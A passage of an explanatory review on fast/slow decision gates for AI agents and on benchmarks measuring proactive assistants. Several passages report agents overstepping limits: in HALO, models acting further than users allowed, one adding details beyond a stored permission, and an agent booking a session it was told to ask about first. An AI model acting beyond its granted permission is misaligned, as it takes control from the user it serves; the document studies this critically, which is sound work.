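The first term is the expected value of the best action after the computation, and the second is the value of the best action now. The cost is usually time or energy. If no computation passes this test, the agent should stop thinking and act.

Thinking has no value if it cannot change what the agent does. Liu (1999) lists this among the basics of Russell and Wefald's theory in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*. For example, a traveller with only one train left to catch gains nothing by studying the timetable. In the original theory, computations also have no effects outside the agent, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tool-using agents, for which gathering information can itself change something in the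 world.

For a gate between two components, the principle can take a simpler form. Suppose a correct decision is worth $V$, the fast component has probability $p_f$ of getting this one right, the slow component has probability $p_s$, and calling the slow one costs $C$. The gate should defer if

$$V(p_s - p_f) > C$$

If $V$ is 10, $C$ is 2 and the fast component has a 60% chance of being right, deferring is worthwhile when the slow component has a 90% chance, since $10 \times (0.9 - 0.6) = 3$, which is more than $C$. It isn't worthwhile when the slow component has a 70% chance, since $10 \times (0.7 - 0.6) = 1$. So a gate that looks only at the fast component's uncertainty will waste effort on questions that are hard for both. The same inequality applies to an agent deciding whether to offer unasked help, but $C$ then includes the interruption to the user.

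SOFAI's metacognitive module estimates these quantities from a record of past attempts. Most other gates defer when they detect a warning sign.

### Low confidence and lack of progress

One common reason to hand over a decision is low confidence. The gate passes the decision to the slow component if the fast component gives its proposed action a probability below a threshold. This can stop a mistake before it happens, but it lets through any mistake the fast component makes with high confidence.

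Another trigger is lack of progress, as in SwiftSage's "stuck" rule. This kind of gate depends on the results of recent actions, so it can catch an agent that is fully confident but keeps pushing a locked door, though only after several actions have failed.

A confidence gate works only if the fast component tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this property, called sensitivity, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A sensitivity of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

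Sensitivity is different from both accuracy and calibration. Imagine a model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and gives each answer a 60% probability. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless to a gate because it is the same for right and wrong answers. A second model also gets 60 right, but it gives the right answers a probability of 30% and the wrong ones 20%. It is badly calibrated, yet a gate with a threshold of 25% would defer every wrong answer and no right ones.

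Calibration still matters if the gate puts the probability into a formula like the one above, or if a designer wants one threshold for different tasks. Psychologists face a similar puzzle, because a person has to notice that a quick answer might be wrong before working out the right one.

### System One decision models

Since September 2026, developers have had a new type of fast component that returns probabilities as a matter of course. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, announced the first, Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI. A developer sends Jev a *state*, such as a customer's message and order history, together with one or more questions about it. Jev returns structured answers that a program can use directly and writes no text. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, it takes three types of question:

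- *Choice* picks an option from a list and gives a probability for each.
- *Score* rates the state on a scale, again with probabilities.
- *Noul* gives the probability that a statement is true.

Jev evaluates all the questions at once, whereas an ordinary LLM produces its answer one token at a time. Almeida puts Jev's response time at 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for leading LLMs. These are the company's own figures.

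Jev's training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, aims for answers with a stated probability of 80% to be right 80% of the time, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Many open models in this class combine an existing language model with a small added network that scores the options. Some then apply a fixed correction, called a temperature, that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. This can improve calibration, but when there are only two options it doesn't change the ranking of answers by confidence, so it cannot improve sensitivity.

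System 1 models typically make small decisions inside larger programs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives examples such as whether an email is spam, which of five tools an agent should call, and whether a reply is safe to display. It also counts older text classifiers as System 1 models, so the name is newer than much of the technology. TypeSafe AI advises developers to split up any question that would need extended reasoning. For example, instead of asking for a rating of a start-up, they should ask separately about its market, its feasibility and what makes it different, then combine the answers with a formula. The developer then does part of the slow thinking in advance by choosing the questions and the formula.

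Jev can pick the wrong option, even though Almeida writes that it "can't hallucinate". That claim is true only in the narrow sense that Jev can't return an option that isn't on the list. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) mentions early evidence that text written to steer such a model can change its choices.

### Choosing which decisions to defer

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) used the video game Doom to test how well these models work with a gate. In Doom, the player fights monsters and looks for the exit from a maze of rooms. Twice a second, software writes a text description of the player's health, nearby enemies, items and doors. The fast model then chooses a command, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item, opening a door or exploring.

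The first part of the study used 600 recorded command questions, with no time limit. An answer was correct if it matched the choice of a hand-written set of rules. Bailo tested nine System One models without training them for the game, and let a reasoning model, Qwen3.6, answer the decisions on which each was least confident. Qwen3.6 was right 69% of the time when it answered every question itself. Four of the fast models had nearly the same accuracy but very different sensitivity:

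| Fast model | Accuracy alone | Calibration error | Sensitivity | Accuracy with least confident 30% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of right answers.

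The right comparison for the last column is deferral at random, because handing some decisions to a better model should help even if the gate has no idea which ones to pick. With the base version of Laya, random deferral gives

$$0.7 \times 0.56 + 0.3 \times 0.69 \approx 0.60$$

Out of 100 decisions, Laya keeps 70 and gets about 39 right, while Qwen3.6 takes 30 and gets about 21 right, for a total of about 60. The total rises to 75 when the gate instead defers the 30 decisions on which Laya is least confident. Even a perfect gate, which deferred only Laya's mistakes, would reach 76, because Laya would keep all 56 of its right answers and Qwen3.6 would correct only about 20 of the 30 mistakes it received.

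Kev 9B was the most accurate of the nine fast models, but deferring its least confident answers did no better than deferring at random. Clef-Flash had one of the two lowest calibration errors, 0.10, but its sensitivity was only 0.68. Picking the fast component by accuracy or by calibration would therefore have missed the model that worked best with a gate.

Laya's confidence was a crude but useful signal. It was high in fights, where Laya was right 98% of the time, and low when the correct choice was to head for the exit, which Laya never got right. Among questions with the same kind of correct answer, it separated right from wrong answers at about chance level (sensitivity 0.52). Kev 9B's confidence did this fairly well (0.74), but that did not help the gate, because the confidence was a poor guide to which kinds of situation Kev handled badly.

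The slow model also has to make different mistakes from the fast one. When Qwen3.6 served as the slow model without reasoning, the gain over random deferral fell from 15 percentage points to 7. It was right 58% of the time, and in 97% of its errors it chose to collect an item, which was also the fast models' most common error.

#### Smaller gains on held-out games

The 15-point gain is too optimistic, because Bailo chose Laya and the 30% rate using the same questions used to measure the gain. To correct for this, Bailo repeatedly split the 42 recorded games in half, chose the fast model and the rate on one half, and tested them on the other. The gain over random deferral was then 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 18.

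The order of the options also mattered. The game always listed them in the same order, and the first was correct in 41% of command questions. When Bailo shuffled them, Laya's sensitivity fell from 0.89 to 0.72, and the held-out gain fell to 8 points (interval 2 to 14). The combination was also 5 points less accurate than Qwen3.6 alone, although the difference could be due to chance.

Confidence-based deferral beat random deferral in every version of this test, but there is no good evidence that the pair was more accurate than the reasoning model alone. The pair's advantage is that it calls the reasoning model much less often. Sensitivity was also strongly correlated with the gain over random deferral. Across the nine models and both orders of the options, the rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

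### The same gate in a running game

Qwen3.6 generated a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, which made it too slow to handle 30% of the decisions in a game that requires two per second. In the live games, Bailo therefore used each plan from Qwen3.6 to guide many decisions. The fast model kept playing while Qwen3.6 reasoned. In most versions, the plan then took over until it succeeded or became impossible, the player took heavy damage, or 45 seconds passed.

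The full gate had five triggers. One was low confidence for three decisions in a row. The other four detected a lack of progress: the player had hardly moved for five seconds, half of the last six commands had failed, the same command had dominated the last 15 seconds, or the player had reached no new area in that time.

Bailo ran 33 three-minute games, three with each version of the agent. One especially useful control had the same gate but always gave the command to explore instead of calling Qwen3.6. The table shows averages per game.

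| Fast model | When the gate opened | Areas visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, typed-decisions | No gate | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | Qwen3.6 made a plan | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | Always explore | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| Laya, base | No gate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Laya, base | Qwen3.6 made a plan | 66 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| Laya, base | Always explore | 81 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

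No version reached the exit in any game. The fixed rule covered at least as much ground as the reasoning model, though the player died more often with the rule. So most of the improvement in exploration seems to come from interrupting the fast model and sticking to a new command for a while, which takes no reasoning.

On the recorded questions, the base version of Laya had done best with a gate, but when it played alone it stood still for all three games. The recorded test could not have predicted this because its rules never counted exploring as the right answer, although the player often needed to explore in the live games.

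Slow reasoning was also a serious problem. In the versions that gave Qwen3.6 some advice about Doom and let it commit to plans, the model was busy for 38% to 70% of the game. By the time a plan took effect, the image it was based on was a median of 9 to 29 seconds old, depending on the version.

A closed door caused all 25 plan failures in the three versions that Bailo used to compare gates. The description of the game did not show whether a door was locked, and the advice mentioned that some doors need keys. The game software suggested opening the door each time, but Qwen3.6 did so only once, and in 17 cases it concluded that it needed a key. Without the advice, it stopped mentioning keys but went back to collecting items. More thinking couldn't solve this, because Qwen3.6 had to try opening a door to find out whether it was locked.

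This study is too small to settle much about live play. The fixed rule's higher death rate comes from 8 deaths against 4 with one fast model and 11 against 2 with the other, all on a single map. Bailo also compared a gate that used only low confidence with one that used only lack of progress. The agent visited more areas with the lack-of-progress gate, 83 to 66, but each gate was tested in only three games, so the difference could easily be chance. The games are more useful as a record of how such an agent fails and as a reason to include a fixed rule in any larger test.

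### Deferring from a small language model to a large one

Slower tests exist for agents whose environment waits while they decide. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small, cheap LLM with a large, expensive one. At each step, the small model writes out some reasoning and then proposes an action. A gate measures the action's uncertainty with the formula CogRouter uses for confidence during training, with the sign reversed. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

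Piatrashyn and colleagues first tested which part of the small model's output they should measure uncertainty in. They had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps from household tasks as sensible or not. Uncertainty about the action had a sensitivity of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for uncertainty about the reasoning before it. They then used 100 practice tasks to set a threshold that would call the large model about five times per task. The designer therefore sets roughly how many calls are made, and the small model's uncertainty determines when, without any estimate of how much each call would help.

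They tested the agent on 400 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and 200 navigation tasks from MiniGrid. The small model here is Qwen3-80B, and the large one is GPT-5.2:

| Agent | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | MiniGrid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 | 85.5% |
| Random deferral | 77.0% | $14.15 | 93.0% |
| Deferral by uncertainty | 80.8% | $16.25 | 95.0% |
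| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45.21 | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the gate matched GPT-5.2's success rate at little more than a third of the cost, while deferring about 15% of steps to the slow component. On MiniGrid, its success rate was four points below GPT-5.2's.

Random deferral accounts for most of the improvement in both columns. On ALFWorld, it provided 8.7 of the gate's 12.5-point gain over the small model. Perhaps a few good steps from a better model are often enough to get an agent out of a loop, regardless of when they come. The remaining 3.8 points better measure what the uncertainty signal adds. Piatrashyn and colleagues found an advantage over random deferral with every pair of models they tested. The signal therefore seems to help, but much less than the comparison with the small model alone suggests.

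The gate also behaved partly like a progress gate. In failing ALFWorld tasks, the small model became less certain as it got further off course, so most deferrals came late. These late calls use more tokens than calls made at random because the prompt contains the whole history of the task. They may also come after the mistake that led to the failure, a weakness the gate was supposed to avoid.

### One fast model for many workflows

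*Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a single fast model for many jobs. Its system, AnyS1, starts from *skills*, written instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. It turns each skill into a program with three kinds of step. Ordinary code carries out the steps that need no judgement, a large LLM writes any open-ended text, and the fast model makes choices from a fixed list. If the fast model's confidence is too low, the LLM makes the choice.

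To train the fast model, Li and colleagues had an agent work in isolated computer environments on tasks based on 1,072 public skills. An LLM labelled the correct choice in each situation twice, with the options in opposite orders, and the researchers kept the 25,986 examples on which both labels agreed. This guards against the order effects that Bailo found. The model has 4 billion parameters and takes 22 to 32 milliseconds per choice, compared with more than 1.5 seconds for the LLM.

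The tests covered customer service (SOPBench), household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the large LLM. The shopping column shows scores out of 100, and the others show success rates.

| Version | SOPBench | ALFWorld | WebShop | Average cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM reads the skill and does every step | 55.2% | 82.8% | 54.9 | – |
| Program, LLM makes every choice | 83.2% | 96.3% | 66.9 | 81% |
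| Program, fast model with a gate | 84.3% | 95.5% | 68.1 | 89% |
| Program, fast model without a gate | 84.3% | 40.3% | 66.3 | 95% |

Turning the instructions into a program produced most of the saving and nearly all of the improvement in success. The fast model then raised the saving from 81% to 89%, which is still worthwhile because it removes about two fifths of the remaining cost.

The gate was essential on ALFWorld but made almost no difference elsewhere. ALFWorld's household tasks involve long searches, where one bad choice can send the agent the wrong way for many steps. With the gate, the fast model made half of the ALFWorld choices and agreed with the LLM on 92% of them, compared with the 68% expected on a random half. The final success rate confirms that the gate kept the fast model from making the harmful choices, which agreement alone can't show because the LLM can be wrong.

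AnyS1 also shows where calibration matters. Li and colleagues trained the fast model with and without *label smoothing*, which teaches it to give the correct option slightly less than full probability. Both versions were right about 82% of the time. But the version without smoothing was often almost certain of its answers even in unfamiliar situations, so a threshold set on one group of tasks worked less well on others. Among the choices the gate accepted, agreement with the reference answers fell from 97.7% to 92.4%.

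Even with smoothing, one threshold did not suit every job. At the same threshold, the fast model made 40% of the customer service choices and agreed with the LLM on all of them, but it made 55% of the shopping choices and agreed on only 80% of those. About 20 practice runs on the new job were enough to find a better threshold, so a designer can fix this easily if practice runs are possible.

### Deferring to a person

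An agent with no slow component can still use a gate, by handing the decision to its user. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, built agents that run biomedical software, such as programs for analysing scans, on a hospital's own computer. An LLM that writes out a command may invent a setting the user never gave, and every later step of the analysis then depends on it. Tzanis and Klontzas avoided this by turning each request into a series of multiple-choice questions for a System One decision model:

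1. The model chooses among all the tools, or "none of these". If the two best options are within 0.3 of each other in probability, it answers a second question about which one has settings that fit the request.
2. It estimates the probability that the chosen tool can do what the user wants. Below 0.5, the agent declines the request.
3. Ordinary code finds the numbers, file names and other values in the request, and the model matches them to the tool's settings. It fills an optional setting only if the probability reaches 0.7.
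4. If a required value is missing, the agent asks the user for it with a fixed message.

The second question about tools is a small example of paying for more computation only when the first answer leaves real doubt.

The best of six such agents chose the right tool, or correctly declined, on 97.0% of 1,952 requests covering 157 tools, compared with 95.2% for the best LLM agent on the same hardware. The larger difference was in invented values, which appeared in 5.5% to 19.7% of the LLM agents' commands and in none of the new agents' commands. The new agents can't invent values because their model can choose only from values in the request or the software's documentation, though it can still put a real value in the wrong place.

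Tzanis and Klontzas also wrote 174 requests that left out a required value. The new agents identified what was missing in 86% to 94% of them, whereas the LLM agents behaved correctly in at most 5.7%. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of System One models, because the new agents had a rule for handling missing values, while the LLM agents received only the request, with no instruction to ask about missing information. The test also used only LLMs small enough to run locally, and its requests spelled out nearly everything the tool needed. A vaguer request, such as one to find the best settings for a scan, would need reasoning that this design leaves to the user.

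## How proactive are current agents, and how is that measured?

A gate like those in the last section controls how much an agent thinks about a decision it already has to make. Neither the gate nor a longer chain of reasoning gives the agent a task to start on its own. Taking initiative requires several other components, and even strong models use them unreliably.

### What initiative requires

Suppose Jordan asks an assistant whether a certain monitor really costs £150, and then buys it. Five days later the price drops to £135, and the shop refunds the difference to anyone who bought within the past week. This example comes from Proactivity-Gym, a simulation introduced in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*. A request-driven assistant answers the question about the price and stops. To get Jordan the £15 back, an assistant needs four more things:

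- *A standing goal* that outlasts the conversation, in this case that Jordan gets a working monitor at a good price.
- *Continuing observation* of the order and the shop's listing after Jordan has stopped asking about them.
- *A trigger other than a request*. This can be an outside event, such as a notification that the listing has changed, or a check that the agent scheduled for itself.
- *A judgement about interrupting*, which covers whether to tell Jordan now, later or never, and whether to submit the claim without asking.

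A slow component can help with the judgement, but it does not supply the goal, the observation or the trigger.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, discusses how software should decide whether to act unasked. In a mixed-initiative program, either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's principles require the software to weigh the benefit of acting against the disruption to the user and the uncertainty about what the user wants, and to leave the user in control. Unlike an answer to a question, unrequested help may come when the user isn't ready for it, and it takes attention away from something else.

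Benchmarks for proactive agents usually supply some of these four parts and test the others, so their scores measure different abilities. A model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another.

### Noticing what the user has not said

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests initiative within a conversation. The user's message prompts the model to reply, so only the content of the reply can be proactive. In one dialogue, a user who has finished preparing an event installation signs off and mentions loading the car after work the next day. One model wishes the user a safe drive. Another suggests packing in reverse order of installation, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first.

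The benchmark contains 198 dialogues with simulated users and 624 points at which a model's reply receives a grade. A language model wrote the criteria for each point before any reply existed, and the tested models saw only the conversation. Sixteen models replied at the same points, which fall into three groups:

| Point in the conversation | What a good reply does | Lowest pass rate | Highest pass rate |
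|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Infers a need from one detail | 20.4% | 72.9% (Qwen3.5-397B) |
| Middle | Combines several details into a new conclusion | 6.5% | 75.4% (GPT-5.5) |
| After the user says the task is done | Adds something useful, based on an earlier detail | 1.0% | 37.2% (GPT-5.5) |

Fourteen of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of the points after completion. Harfi and colleagues classified 1,079 of these failures. In 45%, the model repeated work it had already delivered, and in 44%, it ended with a generic remark.

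General ability predicts this last kind of initiative poorly. Kimi-K2.6 beats GPT-5.5 on one coding benchmark and comes close on another, yet it passed only 7.4% of the points after completion. Across the 16 models, pass rates at the early and middle points had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 with scores on six standard benchmarks, compared with 0.51 for the points after completion.

Harfi and colleagues conclude that default behaviour, rather than a lack of ability, limits the models. To test whether people want this kind of help, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the grading criteria and had it write new replies. People preferred these to the model's ordinary replies in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. This is good evidence that people value such additions, but weaker evidence about the model's ability, because the criteria may have pointed it to the relevant detail.

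GPT-5.5's lead is also less certain than the table suggests, since the grader, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company. On a smaller set of dialogues, GPT-5.5 came first with all three graders used, but it led the next model by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 and by only 8.2 and 5.0 points with graders from two other companies.

### Knowing when to stay silent

ProactBench grades a model only at points where it should contribute, so being too eager doesn't lower its score. Other benchmarks include moments when the agent should do nothing, and can therefore count *false alarms*, interventions that the user did not need or want.

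*From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) introduces ProVoice-Bench, a benchmark for agents that listen to conversations. It has 1,182 samples with artificial speech, and the agent should intervene in about half of them. The four tasks are to act on an implied request, respond when a topic the user named comes up, respond to a sound such as an alarm, and correct a speaker who contradicts information on the user's phone.

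Xu and colleagues tested four models, three of them both with and without thinking. The seven versions correctly chose whether to speak or stay silent 54% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most intervened too readily. The most extreme was Step-Audio-R1 without thinking, which intervened in 94% of the samples that called for intervention and in 87% of those that did not.

Step-Audio-R1 with thinking had the highest accuracy, intervening in 88% of the samples that called for it and 29% of those that didn't. False alarms would be more noticeable in ordinary life, where far fewer than half of all moments call for an interruption. If only 5 moments in 100 called for one, and these rates stayed the same, the model would intervene correctly about 4 times and raise about 28 false alarms.

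Two of the four tasks are also easier than deciding independently when to help. The user has already specified the topic or sound, so the model has to recognise it but not work out whether the user wants an interruption.

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines more of that decision. It includes digital environments for 50 fictional people, each with email, a calendar, chat, contacts, a wallet, databases and files. Events arrive one by one. At each checkpoint the agent can look things up, then either does nothing, alerts the user, prepares something or carries out an action. Twenty human annotators judged 800 responses from each of ten models.

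Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.9% of its responses acceptable. The average was 55.3% and the lowest was 30.4%. Of the rejected responses, 61.2% came too early or went further than the situation justified or the user had allowed.

An agent can exceed its permission in a single message even after retrieving the relevant restriction. In one scenario, a stored permission allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had also retrieved the restriction, but it added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the message as excessive.

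The two best models did nothing most often, in 30% to 32% of their responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro did nothing in only 4%. At 623 checkpoints where annotators judged both Gemini models, 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than 3.8 Flash, and its acceptance rate was 15 points lower. Some of its extra interventions helped, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from acting when it should have waited.

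Staying silent helps only if a model chooses the right moments. The small model Qwen3.5-9B did nothing in 21% of its responses and scored 41.5%, while Qwen3.8-27B almost always intervened and scored 55.1%.

Only one annotator judged each response, and the annotators had similar backgrounds, so people who prefer more or less initiative might have judged differently. The simulation also resets for each checkpoint, so an agent cannot wear out a user's patience.

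### Working for the same person for several days

Proactivity-Gym measures what happens when an agent's actions have later consequences. It contains ten scenarios, each lasting 7 to 10 simulated days, with three versions of the user who differ in how much they want to approve. The researchers tested nine models with three kinds of agent software, which gives the models tools and memory and controls their permissions. Each of the 23 combinations tested completed 90 runs.

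*Foundations of Proactive Agents* sets three objectives. *Task capability* means finding relevant needs and doing the work correctly. *Temporal allocation* means doing the work at the right time, without competing with the user's work for attention or computing power. *Trust* is the user's confidence in the agent. One measure of it is how often the agent goes as far as the user wants, whether that is preparing, suggesting or carrying out an action.

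Jordan's monitor also illustrates the test of temporal allocation. On Tuesday, Jordan has 20 minutes free on the phone. Reviewing the purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20, so there isn't time for both. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add the warranty within 30 days. The agent should therefore raise the purchase now and explicitly postpone the warranty.

| Model and software | Task capability (0–100) | Temporal allocation | Went as far as the user wanted |
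|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B with OpenClaw | 45.5 | 3.9% | 46.4% |

The researchers turned reasoning off for these results. Across all 23 combinations, the agents took up the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other task only 11% of the time. An agent fails if it doesn't mention the other task, so a low score for temporal allocation doesn't always mean the agent chose the wrong priority.

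Agents also did too little when users had given them permission to act. They never made a valid attempt at 77% of the tasks that users wanted them to carry out, and even Claude Opus 5 made no valid attempt at 46%. In HALO, by contrast, agents usually did too much, but 69% of the responses were alerts and only 16% carried out an action. Both results would make sense if current models raise matters too readily but often fail to finish delegated jobs, though the benchmarks differ too much to confirm this.

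#### What people object to

Thirty people, mostly students familiar with language models, read accounts of AI agents' actions and rated them. In one account, the user has told the agent always to ask before booking study sessions, but the agent books a suitable session at a free time without asking.

Errors of this kind lowered trust sharply even though the work was correct. When an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, its trust rating fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, and it rose by only 1.27 points when the agent returned to respecting them. Language models that graded trust penalised these errors less. They rated Claude Opus 5 at an average of 4.6 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.7 for being understandable, although it went as far as the user wanted only about half the time. Developers who rely on automatic graders could therefore miss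 a fault that bothers users a great deal.

Timing mattered more than correctness in some comparisons. Participants accepted correct help only 26.7% of the time when it competed with their current work, but accepted help prepared overnight 97.8% of the time, even when it needed corrections in the morning. This supports the approach of the research agent described earlier, which left unrequested work until its user was asleep. However, participants were only imagining themselves as users, and their actual work was not interrupted.

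### Does more thinking make an agent more proactive?

ProVoice-Bench provides the clearest comparison, because Xu and colleagues ran three models with thinking turned on and off:

| Model | Thinking | Intervened when needed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio | Off | 49% | 26% | 62% |
| MiMo-Audio | On | 74% | 28% | 73% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Off | 69% | 38% | 65% |
| Qwen3-Omni | On | 74% | 17% | 79% |
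| Step-Audio-R1 | Off | 94% | 87% | 54% |
| Step-Audio-R1 | On | 88% | 29% | 79% |

The false alarm rate is how often a model intervened when it should have stayed silent. Thinking improved accuracy for all three models. It helped most consistently when they had to compare a remark with information on the phone, where false alarms fell from 36–96% to 6–8%. But in sound detection, thinking raised false alarms for every model, including from 11% to 53% for MiMo-Audio and from 36% to 68% for Step-Audio-R1. Reasoning can help a model notice that a remark contradicts a calendar, but it may do little to correct a misheard sound.

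Proactivity-Gym varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol running with OpenAI's Codex software. As effort increased from none to very high, task capability rose from 50.0 to 58.9 and temporal allocation rose from 10.0% to 17.2%. The share of tasks in which the agent went as far as the user wanted hardly changed, going from 51.2% to 53.9%.

Replacing Codex with OpenClaw, with reasoning still off, raised task capability to 57.4 and temporal allocation to 25.6%. Changing the software improved timing about twice as much as a large increase in reasoning did. The software controls how an agent keeps track of unfinished work, which probably matters more for postponing a task than longer reasoning does. But OpenClaw isn't better for every model, since Gemma 4 12B scored 11 points lower on task capability with it than with Claude Code.

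HALO also suggests that gathering information matters more than the amount of reasoning. Across its ten models, acceptability had a correlation of 0.89 with the average number of lookup rounds and about 0.51 with the average number of reasoning tokens, the latter calculated from the same published results. Claude Opus 5.5 came within about three points of Gemini 3.8 Flash with less than a quarter of the reasoning.

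Annotators also accepted more alerts when the agent had found or read relevant database or file content (59.0%) than when it had not (40.8%). Neither comparison proves that more searching would improve a given model, because better models may search more. When Pei and colleagues compared alerts at the same checkpoints and adjusted for differences between models, an advantage of about nine percentage points remained.

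### Proactive assistants in use

In September 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a limited form of initiative with Pulse, a feature that did research each night based on a user's past chats and feedback, and presented the results as a set of cards in the morning (*Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, 2025). Users could also let it read their email and calendar. Pulse had a fixed trigger and largely avoided interrupting users because it delivered everything at once. Participants in the Proactivity-Gym study favoured much the same arrangement.

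Choosing what Pulse should show was harder. OpenAI warned that it might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. Many of the students who tried it early found it useful only after they told it what they wanted to see. OpenAI later announced that it would retire Pulse and move its updates into scheduled tasks. On its help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI explains that proactive features had proved most useful when they were personalised, led to action and let the user steer. With a scheduled task, the user takes back some of the initiative by asking for a daily briefing, but ChatGPT still chooses what goes into it.

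Writers in a small trial also wanted control over their AI assistants. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, gave 16 people agents that monitored their writing for a week and offered suggestions. The writers chose each agent's role and when it should step in. Interventions worked best when they fitted the context, respected what the writer was trying to do and left the writer in control.

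OpenAI's *dots*, launched in September 2026, are much closer to having all four parts of initiative. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, a dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and can work towards its user's goals around the clock. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example similar to Jordan's monitor. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This is the company's description of what dots do, not a measured success rate.

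Such constant work is expensive. OpenAI first offered dots only to subscribers on its Pro plan, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Sabrina Ortiz that this was partly because of the computing power they need. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December after making them more efficient.

Other companies now offer similar assistants. *Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026) announced an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent, available at first as a preview for some US subscribers who join a waiting list. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) describes it as a competitor to dots and to Meta's assistant, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people had used Muse, but that figure does not measure how often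 they welcomed help they had not asked for.

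## How can an agent decide when to speak up unasked?

A proactive assistant can interrupt someone who doesn't want help, or stay silent when help would have been welcome. These mistakes are rarely equally serious. An unwanted pop-up takes a few seconds of a programmer's attention, but if the assistant doesn't mention that a backup has stopped running, the programmer could lose weeks of work. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides whether to speak up using a fast gate, which takes into account how bad each mistake would be, and a slower reasoning pass when the decision is close.

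### ProactiveBench

Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on ProactiveBench, a dataset introduced in *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Software recorded people's typing, mouse clicks, web pages and programs as they used computers, and a language model turned the records into short descriptions of events. After each event, an agent either proposes a task or stays silent. The test set has 233 events from these recordings. The 6,790 training events come from a simulation run with GPT-4o.

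In one published sequence lasting about seven seconds, an agent makes three unwelcome offers. First, it offers to review the user's search history when they open Google's home page, then to set up a terminal when they switch to a code editor, and then to provide tutorials or help with writing code when they do nothing.

To grade offers automatically, Lu and colleagues had nine language models propose tasks and asked three people to accept or reject a selection of them. They then trained a small model to imitate the majority verdict, and it agreed with people on 91.7% of 120 held-out cases. Without this training, GPT-4o judged poorly, accepting every offer in the cases where people had seen no need for help.

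The benchmark's main measures are:

- *precision*, the share of the agent's offers that the user accepts
- *recall*, the number of accepted offers divided by that number plus the times the agent stayed silent when the user needed help
- *F1*, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$

ProactiveBench also reports a "false-alarm rate", the share of offers that the user rejects (1 minus precision). ProVoice-Bench uses the same term for how often an agent intervenes when it should have stayed silent, so the two rates aren't comparable. An agent that makes 100 offers and has 23 rejected gets a rate of 23% on ProactiveBench, no matter how often it stayed silent.

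An agent that speaks at every event has perfect recall. GPT-4o-mini came close to doing this and got an F1 of 52, even though users would have rejected 65% of its offers. The best model in the original study, a version of Qwen2-7B trained on the simulated events, reached 66.5 with half its offers rejected. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, later tested newer models with the same judge. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74.4 with 34% of its offers rejected, and GPT-5.4 scored 73.5 with 41% rejected.

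### The cost of speaking and the cost of silence

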